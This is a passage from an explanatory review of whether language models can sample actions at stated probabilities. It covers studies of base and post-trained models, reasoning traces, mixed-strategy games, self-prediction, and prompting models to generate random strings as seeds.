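Base models are not reliable samplers either. All three base models that Jang and colleagues tested missed both uneven five-option targets, with TV distances between 0.30 and 0.37. The base version of Mistral came within 0.03 of a 70/30 target, so an absent-minded driver who needs to go on with probability 2/3 might do better with it, but the base version of Llama missed the same target by 0.15.

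Base models also often fail to give a usable answer. When Sorensen and colleagues tested base models against target distributions with no examples in the prompt, the models put only about half of their probability on valid answers. The researchers rescaled those probabilities before calculating the divergences, so the divergences don't reflect this failure. In another set of 22 tasks, base models given only a description produced valid responses less than 20 per cent of the time, compared with over 70 per cent for post-trained models. An agent built on a base model would need examples in its prompt and software that discards invalid replies.

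The direct comparisons of sampling cover only small open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues found that much larger commercial models also favour particular numbers, but they could test only the post-trained versions because developers rarely give outsiders access to commercial base models.

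## What reasoning before the answer does to the probabilities

Many post-trained models write out their reasoning before they answer. Decoding samples this reasoning trace one token at a time, just as it samples the answer, so an agent's action can depend on random draws made hundreds of tokens before the token that names the action.

### A sum over traces

The probability of an action *a* is a sum over all the traces *r* that the model could write:

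P(*a*) = Σ P(*r*) × P(*a* | *r*).

P(*r*) is the probability that the model writes trace *r*, and P(*a* | *r*) is the probability of the action once it has.

Suppose a prompt tells a model to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. In 85 per cent of calls, the trace concludes that A is the likelier option and so should be the answer, after which A has a probability of 0.999. In the other 15 per cent, the trace concludes that B has to come up sometimes and might as well come up now, after which A has a probability of 0.002. The overall probability of A is

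0.85 × 0.999 + 0.15 × 0.002 ≈ 0.849.

The model's choices vary from call to call, but each one is nearly certain by the time the model reaches the answer. An analyst who reads the final token's probabilities in a single call will see either 0.999 or 0.002, neither of which is close to the outcome distribution or the target.

In this example, less than 1 per cent of the variance in the choice comes from sampling the final token. If *p* is the probability of A after a given trace, the total variance is the average of *p*(1−*p*) plus the variance of *p* between traces. The first term is the final token's contribution, and it is about 0.001 out of a total of about 0.128.

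Changing the temperature for that token alone would therefore have little effect. At a temperature of 2, the two probabilities of A would become about 0.97 and 0.04, and the overall probability would fall only from 0.849 to about 0.83. Raising the temperature for the whole response would also change which traces the model writes, but this might not bring the overall probability closer to the intended one.

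To match B's target probability of 30 per cent, 30 per cent of the reasoning traces would have to end in favour of B. But the argument "A is likelier, so choose A" applies equally whether A's stated probability is 0.51 or 0.99, so there is no reason for its frequency to follow the number in the prompt. The actual split between A and B depends on how often each argument comes up.

### Stated probabilities with and without reasoning

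Foster tested three open-weight models on a task with two letters and stated probabilities, both with and without reasoning before the answer. He used the same weights and a temperature of 1 in both conditions, so the results can be compared directly. The table gives the share of replies that chose the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal, and the average error in percentage points over all nine target probabilities.

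| Model | Less likely letter, immediate | Less likely letter, reasoning | Error, immediate | Error, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.7% | 0% | 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0% | 18.2 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 37.8% | 1.2% | 29.8 | 18.7 |
| Perfect sampler | 17.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Reasoning removed nearly all the variation that Qwen3.8 and Nemotron had shown. The commercial models, which Foster ran only with reasoning, also showed almost no variation. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never chose the less likely letter in 960 replies each, and GPT-6 Luna chose it six times.

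Nemotron's error fell even though its choices became almost deterministic. Without reasoning, it had favoured whichever letter the instruction named. With reasoning, it nearly always identified the likelier letter and chose it. A model that always chose the likelier letter, and split evenly when the probabilities were equal, would have an error of about 15.4 points. With reasoning, all six models had errors between 15.5 and 18.7 points.

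Most of the difference from 15.4 comes from the 50 per cent target, where neither letter is more likely. Gemma chose the named letter in 45 per cent of replies when the prompt listed it first and in 95 per cent when it was second. For Gemini, the figures were 35 and 67 per cent, so its overall share of 51 per cent again combines two different biases.

Foster also searched the traces for certain phrases, which shows only whether the phrases occurred. A statement that the model could not produce a random outcome appeared in 88 per cent of Nemotron's replies and 68 per cent of Qwen3.8's. The result of an imagined draw, such as a die roll or a random number, appeared in 82 per cent of Nemotron's replies and 65 per cent of Gemma's. Fair draws would have picked the less likely letter about one time in six, but Gemma never chose it.

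An experiment by Jang and colleagues helps explain why imagined draws fail. They told GPT-4o to write down the cumulative probabilities of the options, draw a number *u* between 0 and 1, and give the option whose range contained *u*. This method would be exact if *u* were truly random, but when GPT-4o produced *u* itself, the average TV distance over five targets was 0.48, compared with 0.52 for the plain prompt.

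For the 70/30 target, every *u* that GPT-4o wrote was between 0.23 and 0.65. The rule gives A for any *u* below 0.7, and GPT-4o correctly answered A in all 200 calls. For two of the five-option targets, its answer usually didn't match *u*. The two matched in 37.5 per cent of calls when the options were equally likely and in 20 per cent when the target was 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Jang and colleagues also tried a step-by-step prompt, which lowered the average distance to 0.43. About three-quarters of that improvement came from the fair coin, where the distance fell from 0.475 to 0.11. However, the prompt told GPT-4o to go through the steps silently and give only the result. GPT-4o wrote no reasoning trace, so the improvement is better evidence about prompt wording than about reasoning.

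Turning reasoning off does not fix the problem either. Earlier studies had suggested that long traces can make models overthink, so Gu and colleagues disabled reasoning and asked for the number alone. The models still missed their targets, and some of Qwen3's biases, including its preference for 42, grew stronger. With reasoning on, the traces generally described the target correctly, but the answers did not follow it. More capable models had the same problem. When Gemini 3.0 Pro was asked for a number from a normal distribution in 1,024 independent calls, a test of whether its answers fit that distribution gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴².

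Reasoning made Qwen3.8 more deterministic in one experiment, while removing it made Qwen3 more deterministic in another. The models and tasks differ, but both results are consistent with summing an answer's probability over reasoning traces. Reasoning reduces variation when the immediate answer varies but the traces all reach the same conclusion, and adds variation when the immediate answer is fixed but the traces reach different conclusions.

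### Calculating the equilibrium and then choosing one action

Both effects appear in Foster's matching pennies game. He measured how often two independent replies to the same prompt chose the same action. The next table shows the results when Row's prize for matching on Top was eight times the base prize (*k* = 8).

| Model | Row, immediate | Row, reasoning | Column, immediate | Column, reasoning |
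|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 60% | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 99% | 84% | 75% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 54% | 94% | 55% | 87% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 78% | 78% |

Only Gemma as Column became less consistent when it reasoned before answering. It chose Left in 14.7 per cent of its replies, close to the equilibrium share of 12.5 per cent, so someone who saw only these frequencies could think it was mixing its choices on purpose.

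To find out how models reached their choices, Foster read 68 randomly selected replies from games with *k* = 4 and *k* = 8 and a base prize of $100. For Gemma and Haiku as Column, he selected equal numbers of replies ending in Left and in Right. In all ten of its Column replies, Gemma calculated the equilibrium probabilities correctly and then argued for a single action.

The five that chose Right predicted that Row would try for the large prize, and added that Right had the larger equilibrium probability. The five that chose Left assumed that Row would anticipate Column's choice, which would leave Column with $100 either way. They broke the tie by comparing the players' combined earnings, which at *k* = 8 are $900 for Left and Top and $300 for Right and Bottom.

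Haiku's 20 replies as Column split in a similar way. It chose Left in ten, always citing joint earnings, and Right in the other ten, always citing Right's larger equilibrium probability. Seventeen of the 20 replies gave the correct equilibrium probabilities, two gave one half, and one left the calculation unfinished.

The share of Left therefore seems to depend on how often the models accept the argument from joint earnings. That argument is unrelated to the equilibrium probability, and it gets stronger as *k* rises, because the joint earnings from Left and Top grow from $500 to $900. The equilibrium share of Left halves from 25 per cent at *k* = 4 to 12.5 per cent at *k* = 8, but Gemma's share fell only from 16.2 to 14.7 per cent, and Haiku's from 19.4 to 16.7 per cent.

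Foster's evidence is limited because he devised his categories after reading replies, and because the reason given in a trace may not have produced the choice. He also did not report the token probabilities at the end of the traces, so the near-certainty in the worked example is an assumption.

As Row, the models mostly chose Top. If Column chooses Left with probability *q*, Top earns more than Bottom whenever *q* is greater than 1/*k*. In equilibrium *q* is exactly 1/*k* and the two actions earn the same. Five of the six Qwen3.8 replies that Foster read treated Left and Right as equally likely, which at *k* = 8 makes Top worth $450 on average and Bottom $150. Three of Gemma's six replies simply judged that *q* was above 1/*k*. The other three noted that both actions have the same lowest payoff and that Top's highest payoff is larger.

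Gemini's reasoning as Row contradicted its own behaviour as Column. As Row, it usually chose Top, reasoning that Column would choose Left often enough. As Column, it expected Row to choose Top and so chose Right in all 720 replies at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. Against a Column player who always chooses Right, Bottom would earn Row $200 and Top only $100. Foster points out that these choices fit level-k thinking, a theory of human play in which a level-1 player expects the opponent to choose at random and a level-2 player expects a level-1 opponent.

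Foster cites similar findings. Silva (2025), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found that models could state the equilibrium of matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors but failed to play it. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, found that models' choices in matching pennies become nearly deterministic.

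### Did the model intend to mix?

An equilibrium that a model calculates is a fact about the game. It becomes a target distribution only if the model adopts it as its plan or the prompt prescribes it. Foster's game prompt does not prescribe it. The prompt describes a one-time decision and does not mention randomizing or even tell the model to maximize its earnings. A reply that calculates "Left with probability 1/8" and then chooses Right has therefore not necessarily failed to carry out an intention.

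A model also has a good argument for not mixing in a single game. If Row plays the equilibrium, Column earns $150 on average from either action, so it loses nothing by simply choosing Right. Column can lose money when an opponent is able to learn from many replies to the same prompt, but the prompt gives the model no reason to expect that. If a model chooses one action for this reason, it has made a decision about strategy, and its frequencies don't show whether it could have implemented a mixture.

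Some replies do suggest an intention that the model then dropped. One Gemma reply noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. A player who flips a coin also ends up naming one action, so having to pick one is not a reason to avoid choosing at random. The replies that chose Right for its larger equilibrium probability similarly replaced a mixture with its most likely action. The models did the same in the task with stated probabilities, where the intended mixture was clear.

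### Offering the model a random choice

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, supplied the randomness and observed whether models chose to use it. The models played a game based on an old Chinese story about a horse race. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each round, both players pick an unused horse at the same time, and the faster horse wins a point for its player. If the horses are equally fast, the players share the point. The player with more points after seven rounds wins.

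Choosing at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium. If an opponent does this, a player's horses are paired with the opponent's at random whatever order she plays them in, so no strategy can improve her chances. This equilibrium is much less obvious than the one in matching pennies, which is partly why Yang chose the game.

Before each move, the software gave the model a horse drawn at random from those it had left, and told the model it could use the suggestion if it wanted to randomize. Yang then compared how likely the model's moves were if it tended to follow the suggestions and if it ignored them. With seven horses left, a model that tended to follow the suggestions would pick the suggested horse with probability 0.66, and a model that ignored them would pick it with probability 1/7. A match in the first round is therefore about 4.6 times as likely if the model is following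 the suggestions.

Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent, including themselves, under each of three prompts. One prompt told the story and encouraged clever play, a second gave only the rules, and a third stated that choosing uniformly at random was the equilibrium. The two models that Yang classed as weak, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, largely ignored the suggestions under every prompt. Doubao kept playing its fastest horse early and did not adapt. The stronger models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the suggestions more when the prompt stated the equilibrium and the opponent was also strong. Under the story prompt, o4-mini at first guessed that random play was the equilibrium, then doubted it and looked for something more complicated.

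Against weak opponents, the strong models stopped randomizing and exploited the opponents' habits. This is reasonable, because a player who can predict her opponent can do better than the equilibrium. A low rate of following suggestions can therefore reflect a sound choice of strategy. A model that ignored the suggestions and randomized in some other way would also get a low score, so although a high score on Yang's measure can confirm that a model decided to randomize, a low score doesn't rule it out.

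Foster's models also differed when he offered them random numbers in matching pennies. At *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, Haiku requested one for nearly every decision, which suggests that it had intended to mix its actions but lacked a means of doing so. Gemma rarely requested one, although it had calculated the same kind of equilibrium in its traces. The offer may have prompted Haiku to randomize, so this comparison does not settle what Haiku would have intended without it.

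## What models can state about a distribution and about their own behaviour

When Gemma and Haiku played Column, most of their replies gave the correct equilibrium probabilities, but the models did not choose actions at those rates. A model that gives the right probabilities may be restating a distribution in the prompt, inferring one that the prompt only implies, or predicting how often it will itself give each answer.

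A model may need to give different answers when it restates a probability from its prompt and when it predicts its own choices. If a prompt tells GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7, the correct restatement is 0.7, but the correct prediction is close to 1, because GPT-4o chose A in all 200 of Jang and colleagues' calls. A model that answers 0.7 both times has repeated its instructions without predicting its behaviour.

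### Restating a distribution

Jang and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o restates the five target distributions they used to compare base and post-trained models. They asked for a list of 20 draws whose frequencies matched the target in one prompt, and for the probability of each option, in a machine-readable format, in another. The average TV distance from the target was 0.03 for both prompts, compared with 0.52 when GPT-4o gave one answer per call.

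Jang and colleagues scored the written probabilities by having ordinary software draw 200 samples from them. A perfect sampler would have an average distance of about 0.04 on these targets, so the probabilities were probably exact. GPT-4o only had to copy them from the prompt, which specified the target.

The lists were also descriptions of the target distribution, though they looked like random draws. GPT-4o put the 20 items in nearly the same order in all ten lists for each target, and its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to a single item, which cannot show proportions, the distances rose to between 0.30 and 0.60, about the same as for ordinary single answers. With five items, none was above 0.20.

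Newer models have the same problem to varying degrees. The table gives average TV distances over the five targets.

| Model | One answer per call | List of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

Post-training does not seem to harm restatement. For Llama 3.1 8B, it made single answers less accurate but slightly reduced the average distance of the lists, from 0.08 to 0.06.

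### Naming a distribution and calculating its probabilities

Restating is harder when the prompt gives a formula or describes a random process instead of listing a probability for each outcome. Arabi and colleagues described such processes to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and asked it to name the distribution and its parameters. One question described repeated trials that each succeed with probability 0.551 and a count of the trials up to the first success, so the correct answer was a geometric distribution with *p* = 0.551. In five of six families of distributions, the model was right for 90 to 100 per cent of the targets. When it drew from the targets in those five families, its median excess TV ranged from 0.37 to 0.82.

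The naming test requires the model to recognize the process, but the parameters are already in the question. Calculating the probability of each outcome takes more work. One of Arabi and colleagues' other prompts describes the highest of three four-sided dice, which equals *x* with probability

(*x*/4)³ − ((*x*−1)/4)³.

The outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 1/64, 7/64, 19/64 and 37/64. A model can correctly repeat that there are three four-sided dice without calculating any of these probabilities.

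Arabi and colleagues asked the small model to write out five outcomes with their probabilities for each of 100 targets, including some of this kind. The lists their software could read had a median TV distance of 0.71 from the target. With one version of the prompt, for 46 targets the model gave every outcome it listed a probability of zero, and for another 14 it listed only impossible outcomes.

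Part of this error may come from the format. If a target has 20 equally likely outcomes, even a perfect list of five has a TV distance of 0.75, because it leaves out three-quarters of the probability. The lists also mostly covered different families from the naming test, so the two results don't show that the model could name a distribution but not calculate its probabilities. Arabi and colleagues limit their conclusion about written probabilities to models of this size. Jang and colleagues' results for larger models are compatible with that conclusion, since their targets had at most five options and required no calculation.

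### Inferring a distribution from context

A survey prompt contains a question and its answer options but not the proportion of people who chose each one. In their full survey test, Jang and colleagues used 100 questions from the Pew Research Center to compare the answers GPT-4o gave as 100 simulated people with a distribution of answers it wrote in a single response. The average TV distance from the real results was 0.46 for the simulated people and 0.22 for the written distributions.

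Chance variation explains little of this difference, because 100 perfect draws from five options would have an expected distance of at most about 0.08. Lack of variety is a more likely cause. When Jang and colleagues repeated each of 100 combinations of a person and a question 50 times, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the combinations.

Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's written distributions were furthest from the real results, their average distance was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the simulated people. Jang and colleagues note that *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) had already found that models describe the distribution of opinions better than they sample from it.

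A distance of 0.22 is still much larger than the 0.03 for restating a target. An agent that has to work out its own probabilities can therefore start from a wrong distribution, and sampling from it perfectly would not remove the error.

For a small model, though, inferring the probabilities may not be the main difficulty. Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to draw coloured balls from an urn and to answer opinion questions as people in a given country would. The model sampled about equally badly whether the prompt stated the probabilities or the model had to infer them from the contents of the urn or the name of the country. With stated probabilities, the median excess TV was 0.33 for the urns and 0.26 for the opinions. With inferred probabilities, it was 0.31 over both tasks.

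### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They asked a model hypothetical questions about how it would respond to a prompt, such as what the second character of its response would be. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. In a separate call, they gave it the prompt alone and compared its response with the prediction.

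Before any special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer to that type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour and tested them on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent.

A model could improve in this way by learning general patterns in its answers, as an outside observer might. To test whether models know more about themselves than such an observer could learn, Binder and colleagues also trained each model on examples of another model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent when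 Llama predicted it. Binder and colleagues took this as evidence of introspection, by which they mean self-knowledge that doesn't come from training data.

One test by Binder and colleagues comes close to measuring whether a model can predict its answer frequencies. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent. It should predict "a" as the second character of its answer 70 per cent of the time. They sampled each answer and each prediction 20 times at a temperature of 1. On a task of this kind, training Llama to predict itself reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. The training examples contained only the model's answers at a temperature of 0, so they did not show how often it would give other answers. The improvement was smaller for other properties of Llama's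 answers.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that such comparisons need a better control. If Llama and GPT-4o differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, Llama may predict its own behaviour better than GPT-4o can without any special access to its own workings. The ideal comparison is with a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in the random numbers used to start its training.

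Song and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, including pairs of nearly identical models, with no extra training. In one experiment, they read the probabilities that each model gave to two possible next words, then asked the model which word was the better continuation and compared its answer with those probabilities. If models can introspect, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model, but they did not. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model had no further advantage when the probabilities were its own. A second experiment, on grammar, gave the same result. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger commercial models might do better.

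The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither found clear self-knowledge in models without special training, and Song and colleagues did not test models that had it. The dispute is over whether Binder and colleagues' training brought out introspection. One of their experiments supports introspection without relying on a comparison with a different model. After they trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

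Even the positive results are narrow. Binder and colleagues' models failed to beat simple guessing when the response was long, such as when predicting the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by simulating its answer internally, which would work for one word but not for a whole text. If so, predicting a choice that follows hundreds of tokens of reasoning should be especially hard. Training also didn't clearly improve a model's ability to coordinate with copies of itself. On the Situational Awareness Dataset (2024), which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, the trained models improved on a task of predicting tokens but not consistently on the others.

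These two studies tested only models from 2024 or earlier. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites several newer studies, including one on whether models recognize noise applied to their internal activations. Recognizing noise is a different ability from predicting how often they will choose A.

In Foster's task, Nemotron often stated that it could not produce a random outcome. This is not a self-prediction either, because a model could have learned it from text about language models and it does not estimate how often the model will choose each letter.

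### Acting on a self-prediction

A model's correct prediction of its own behaviour may become wrong once it is added to the prompt. Suppose a model should choose A with probability 0.7 but chooses it in 95 per cent of calls. The model correctly predicts the 95 per cent, and a developer adds that prediction to its prompt so that it can compensate. The model may then choose A at a different rate. Binder and colleagues avoided this problem because the call that produced the answer never included the prediction.

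Let *s* be the share of A reported in the prompt, and *f*(*s*) the share the model produces after reading it. The report is accurate only if *f*(*s*) = *s*, that is, if *s* is a fixed point of *f*. The model can meet its target of 0.7 with an accurate report only if *f*(0.7) = 0.7.

Now suppose the model corrects its choices in proportion to the reported error:

*f*(*s*) = 0.95 − *k*(*s* − 0.7),

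where *k* is the strength of the correction. At *k* = 1, a report of 95 per cent leads the model to choose A in exactly 70 per cent of calls. This looks like success, but the report is now false. If the developer measures the new frequency and updates the report to 70 per cent, the model has nothing to correct and goes back to 95 per cent. The only accurate report is the solution of *s* = 0.95 − (*s* − 0.7), which is 82.5 per cent, and the model then chooses A too often.

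For any *k*, the accurate report is 0.7 + 0.25/(1 + *k*).

| Strength of correction *k* | Share of A after a report of 95% | Only accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 86.7% |
| 1 | 70% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 45% | 78.3% |
| 4 | 0% | 75% |

A stronger correction brings the accurate report closer to the target but never all the way, because a reported error of zero produces no correction. When *k* is 1 or more, a developer who starts with a report of 95 per cent and keeps measuring and updating it will never settle on the accurate report. At *k* = 1, the developer could leave the false report of 95 per cent in place, but that means tuning the prompt from outside, using frequencies the developer has already measured.

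If a model's behaviour changes abruptly with the probability it reports, there may be no accurate report. Suppose it chooses A in 5 per cent of calls when its report puts the probability of A above 70 per cent, and in 95 per cent of calls otherwise. Only a report of 5 or 95 per cent could be accurate, but reporting either one leads the model to choose A at the other rate.

Jang and colleagues tried a version of this correction. They told GPT-4o the frequencies they had measured in its earlier behaviour, so it didn't need to predict them, and said that these were far from the target. The average TV distance fell only from 0.52 to 0.47. It fell from 0.475 to 0.305 for the fair coin and from 0.743 to 0.655 for the uniform choice among five options, and did not change for the other three targets.

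Another prompt described GPT-4o's tendency to favour one answer and told it to counteract this. The distance fell from 0.30 to 0.125 for the 70/30 target but rose for three of the other four targets. For the target of 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, it rose from 0.60 to 0.78. As with the post-trained Mistral on the same target, a distance this large means that GPT-4o mostly gave answers that should be rare, which looks like overcorrection. Jang and colleagues did not put the new frequencies back into the prompt, so their results don't show whether repeated updates would converge.

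To lower its rate of choosing A from 95 to 70 per cent, a model has to switch to B in about 26 per cent of the calls in which it would have chosen A. Every call has the same prompt and the same report, so an argument for switching applies equally to all of them. To switch only some of them, the model has to make another random choice with a stated probability, and for that it needs something that varies from call to call.

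## Randomness generated in the model's own text

The text that a model writes before its answer can vary from call to call. The model can use this variation to choose actions with the intended probabilities if the text contains enough randomness and the model has a way to convert that randomness into a choice.

### How much randomness a choice needs

Entropy measures the randomness of a draw in bits. For outcomes with probabilities *p*ᵢ, it is

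*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 choice, the log-probabilities of its two answers differed by 14.75 nats, so the entropy was about 0.000009 bits. About 100,000 such answers would be needed to supply the randomness of one 70/30 choice.

A string can supply much more randomness, because each character adds whatever uncertainty remains once the earlier characters are known. Even heavily biased characters help. Qwen3-8B's random digit was one value 66 per cent of the time and another 31 per cent, which gives it an entropy of just over 1 bit. If each digit in a string of 24 added that much, the string would have more than 25 bits.

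Entropy depends on how the string varies between calls, not on how random it looks. If a model writes "x7Kq9" in every call, the string has zero entropy.

Entropy is an average over strings, so it can be high even when one string is far too common. Suppose a model writes the same string in 90 per cent of calls and a completely random 100-bit string in the rest. The entropy is over 10 bits, but no rule can turn these strings into a 70/30 choice, because whichever action the common string leads to has a probability of at least 0.9. Proofs about extracting randomness therefore use min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the most likely string, or about 0.15 bits in this example.

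### String Seed of Thought

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, proposed prompting a model to write a complex, unpredictable string before it reasons about a request. The model then bases every random decision in its reasoning on the string, using all of its characters, and gives its answer between tags so that software can read it.

The prompt leaves the model to find a formula for turning the string into an action. Misaki and Akiba had another model classify 1,200 of DeepSeek-R1's responses and found two main formulas. The simpler one adds up the characters' ASCII codes (the standard numbers computers use for characters) and takes the remainder after dividing by some number *M*.

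For a 70/30 choice, the model can add up the string's character codes, divide the sum by 10, and choose A if the remainder is between 0 and 6 or B if it is 7, 8 or 9. Suppose it writes "Vq3xK9". The codes are 86, 113, 51, 120, 75 and 57, which add up to 502. The remainder is 2, so the model chooses A. If the last character had been "z", with code 122, the sum would have been 567 and the model would have chosen B. The formula is deterministic, so all the randomness has to come from the string.

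The other formula, a rolling hash, multiplies each character's code by a different power of a base number before adding, so the order of the characters can affect the result. DeepSeek-R1 often used it when the probabilities were unequal. But it is no improvement on the plain sum when the base is 31, a common choice in programming, and the result is divided by 10. Every power of 31 ends in 1, so both formulas leave the same remainder.

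### Why a biased string can give an accurate choice

Adding the codes of several characters can cancel out their biases. Suppose each character independently has an odd code with probability 0.7, and the model chooses heads if the sum is odd. The probability of heads is 70 per cent with one character, 42 per cent with two, 53.2 per cent with three and 50.5 per cent with five. With ten, it is within 0.01 percentage points of 50 per cent.

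Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this. If *d*ᵢ is the TV distance between the remainder of character *i* and a uniform choice among *M* remainders, the sum's remainder has a TV distance from uniform of at most

½√(*M* − 1) × (2*d*₁)(2*d*₂)…(2*d*ₙ).

The limit falls as the string gets longer if most of the distances are below 1/2. In the coin example, each distance is 0.2, and the formula gives the exact error.

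This version of the theorem requires *M* to be prime, so it does not apply to 10. If a model used only characters with even codes, the sum would always be even, and the remainder could only be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Even if these five remainders were equally likely, the rule for a 70/30 choice would produce an 80/20 split. Misaki and Akiba cover other values of *M* in a separate theorem.

The characters must also be independent. If each character's code were odd half the time but always had the same parity as the one before it, every two-character string would have an even sum.

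Another theorem allows characters to depend on earlier ones, but it requires a formula picked at random from a suitable family. Suppose there are *L* possible characters and each has a probability of at least ε, whatever came before. The chance that two independent draws of the next character match is then at most

*c* = (1 − (*L* − 1)ε)² + (*L* − 1)ε².

For a string of *n* characters, the randomly picked formula gives a result within total variation distance √*M*/(2*s*) × *c*^(*n*/2) of uniform, with probability at least 1 − *s*.

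For strings of digits, with *M* = 10 and *s* = 0.05, the limit on the error depends heavily on how predictable the digits are. If ε is 0.05, no digit is more than 55 per cent likely, and 24 digits keep the error below 0.0001. If ε is 0.01, a digit can be 91 per cent likely, and the limit for 24 digits is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Reducing the limit to 0.01 then takes about 86 digits.

Both theorems assume that the model applies the formula correctly. They also don't cover a model that makes up its formula after seeing the string, since it could then pick a formula that gives a particular answer.

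### Results by model, string length and reasoning length

Misaki and Akiba compared their prompt with one that also asked for reasoning but not for a string. The next table gives TV distances for a 70/30 choice and for a choice among nine options, one with probability 0.36 and the others with 0.08 each. Each figure is an average over ten batches of 100 calls.

| Model | 70/30, no string | 70/30, string | Nine options, no string | Nine options, string |
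|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.297 | 0.062 | 0.638 | 0.245 |
| GPT-4o | 0.300 | 0.108 | 0.633 | 0.222 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.280 | 0.131 | 0.230 | 0.148 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.262 | 0.043 | 0.458 | 0.137 |
| Random-number generator | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

With 100 calls, a perfect sampler has an expected distance of about 0.037 on the first target and 0.106 on the second. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 came close to both distances, which Misaki and Akiba attribute to the models' long reasoning. But o4-mini-high also reasons before it answers, and it had the largest error on the 70/30 choice.

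The method also worked against programs that looked for patterns. Misaki and Akiba had a model play rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs, with 100 games per match. The programs had access to all the earlier moves, but the model did not. With the string, the model's average score was close to zero, the expected score for a perfectly random player. The model scored lower when prompted to play the equilibrium strategy without a string, and it lost consistently when free to choose its moves in any way.

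To test the effect of string length, Misaki and Akiba told DeepSeek-R1 how many characters to write and repeated the nine-option task.

| Characters requested | TV distance |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.446 |
| 16 | 0.222 |
| 24 | 0.141 |
| 32 | 0.151 |
| 64 | 0.244 |
| 128 | 0.264 |

Eight characters were hardly better than no string, which gave 0.458. The improvement up to 24 characters fits the theory, but the later decline does not, because a longer string should never do worse if the model calculates correctly. Misaki and Akiba attribute the decline to arithmetic errors.

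Misaki and Akiba controlled how long another model, s1.1-32B, reasoned before it gave a whole number from 0 to 127. The numbers were much closer to uniformly distributed after 30,000 tokens of reasoning than after 512.

They also ran this model at a temperature of 0 and found that its strings became more complex as its reasoning got longer. They conclude that reasoning alone can produce high-entropy strings, without randomness from decoding. However, each prompt in this test included the strings the model had already written, so the prompts were all different. Given the same prompt each time, a model at a temperature of 0 should write the same string, however complex.

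### Where the string method fails

QwQ-32B did slightly worse on a fair coin with the string, and its TV distance rose from 0.050 to 0.066. Misaki and Akiba examined 1,000 of its responses and found that 947 of the strings began with "7". This bias would do little harm if the model always used the whole string, but in 50 responses it used only the first character. Of those 50 strings, 45 began with "7", and the model answered tails for 43 of the 45. This shifted the overall share of tails by only about two percentage points, but a model that always used the first character would give the same answer almost every time.

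Small models often cannot carry out the method. On a fair coin, Qwen3-1.7B's Jensen-Shannon divergence rose from 0.021 to 0.107 when it used the string, which is roughly equivalent to going from a 70/30 split to a 90/10 split. Qwen3-4B also got worse on the fair coin and on a choice among three equal options. Qwen3-thinking-4B, which is the same size but has more training in reasoning, improved on all five of Misaki and Akiba's targets.

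Continuous numbers are harder to sample too. For uniform numbers between 0 and 1, the string reduced DeepSeek-R1's average KS statistic only from 0.220 to 0.187. With 100 samples, a perfect sampler would exceed about 0.134 only 5 per cent of the time.

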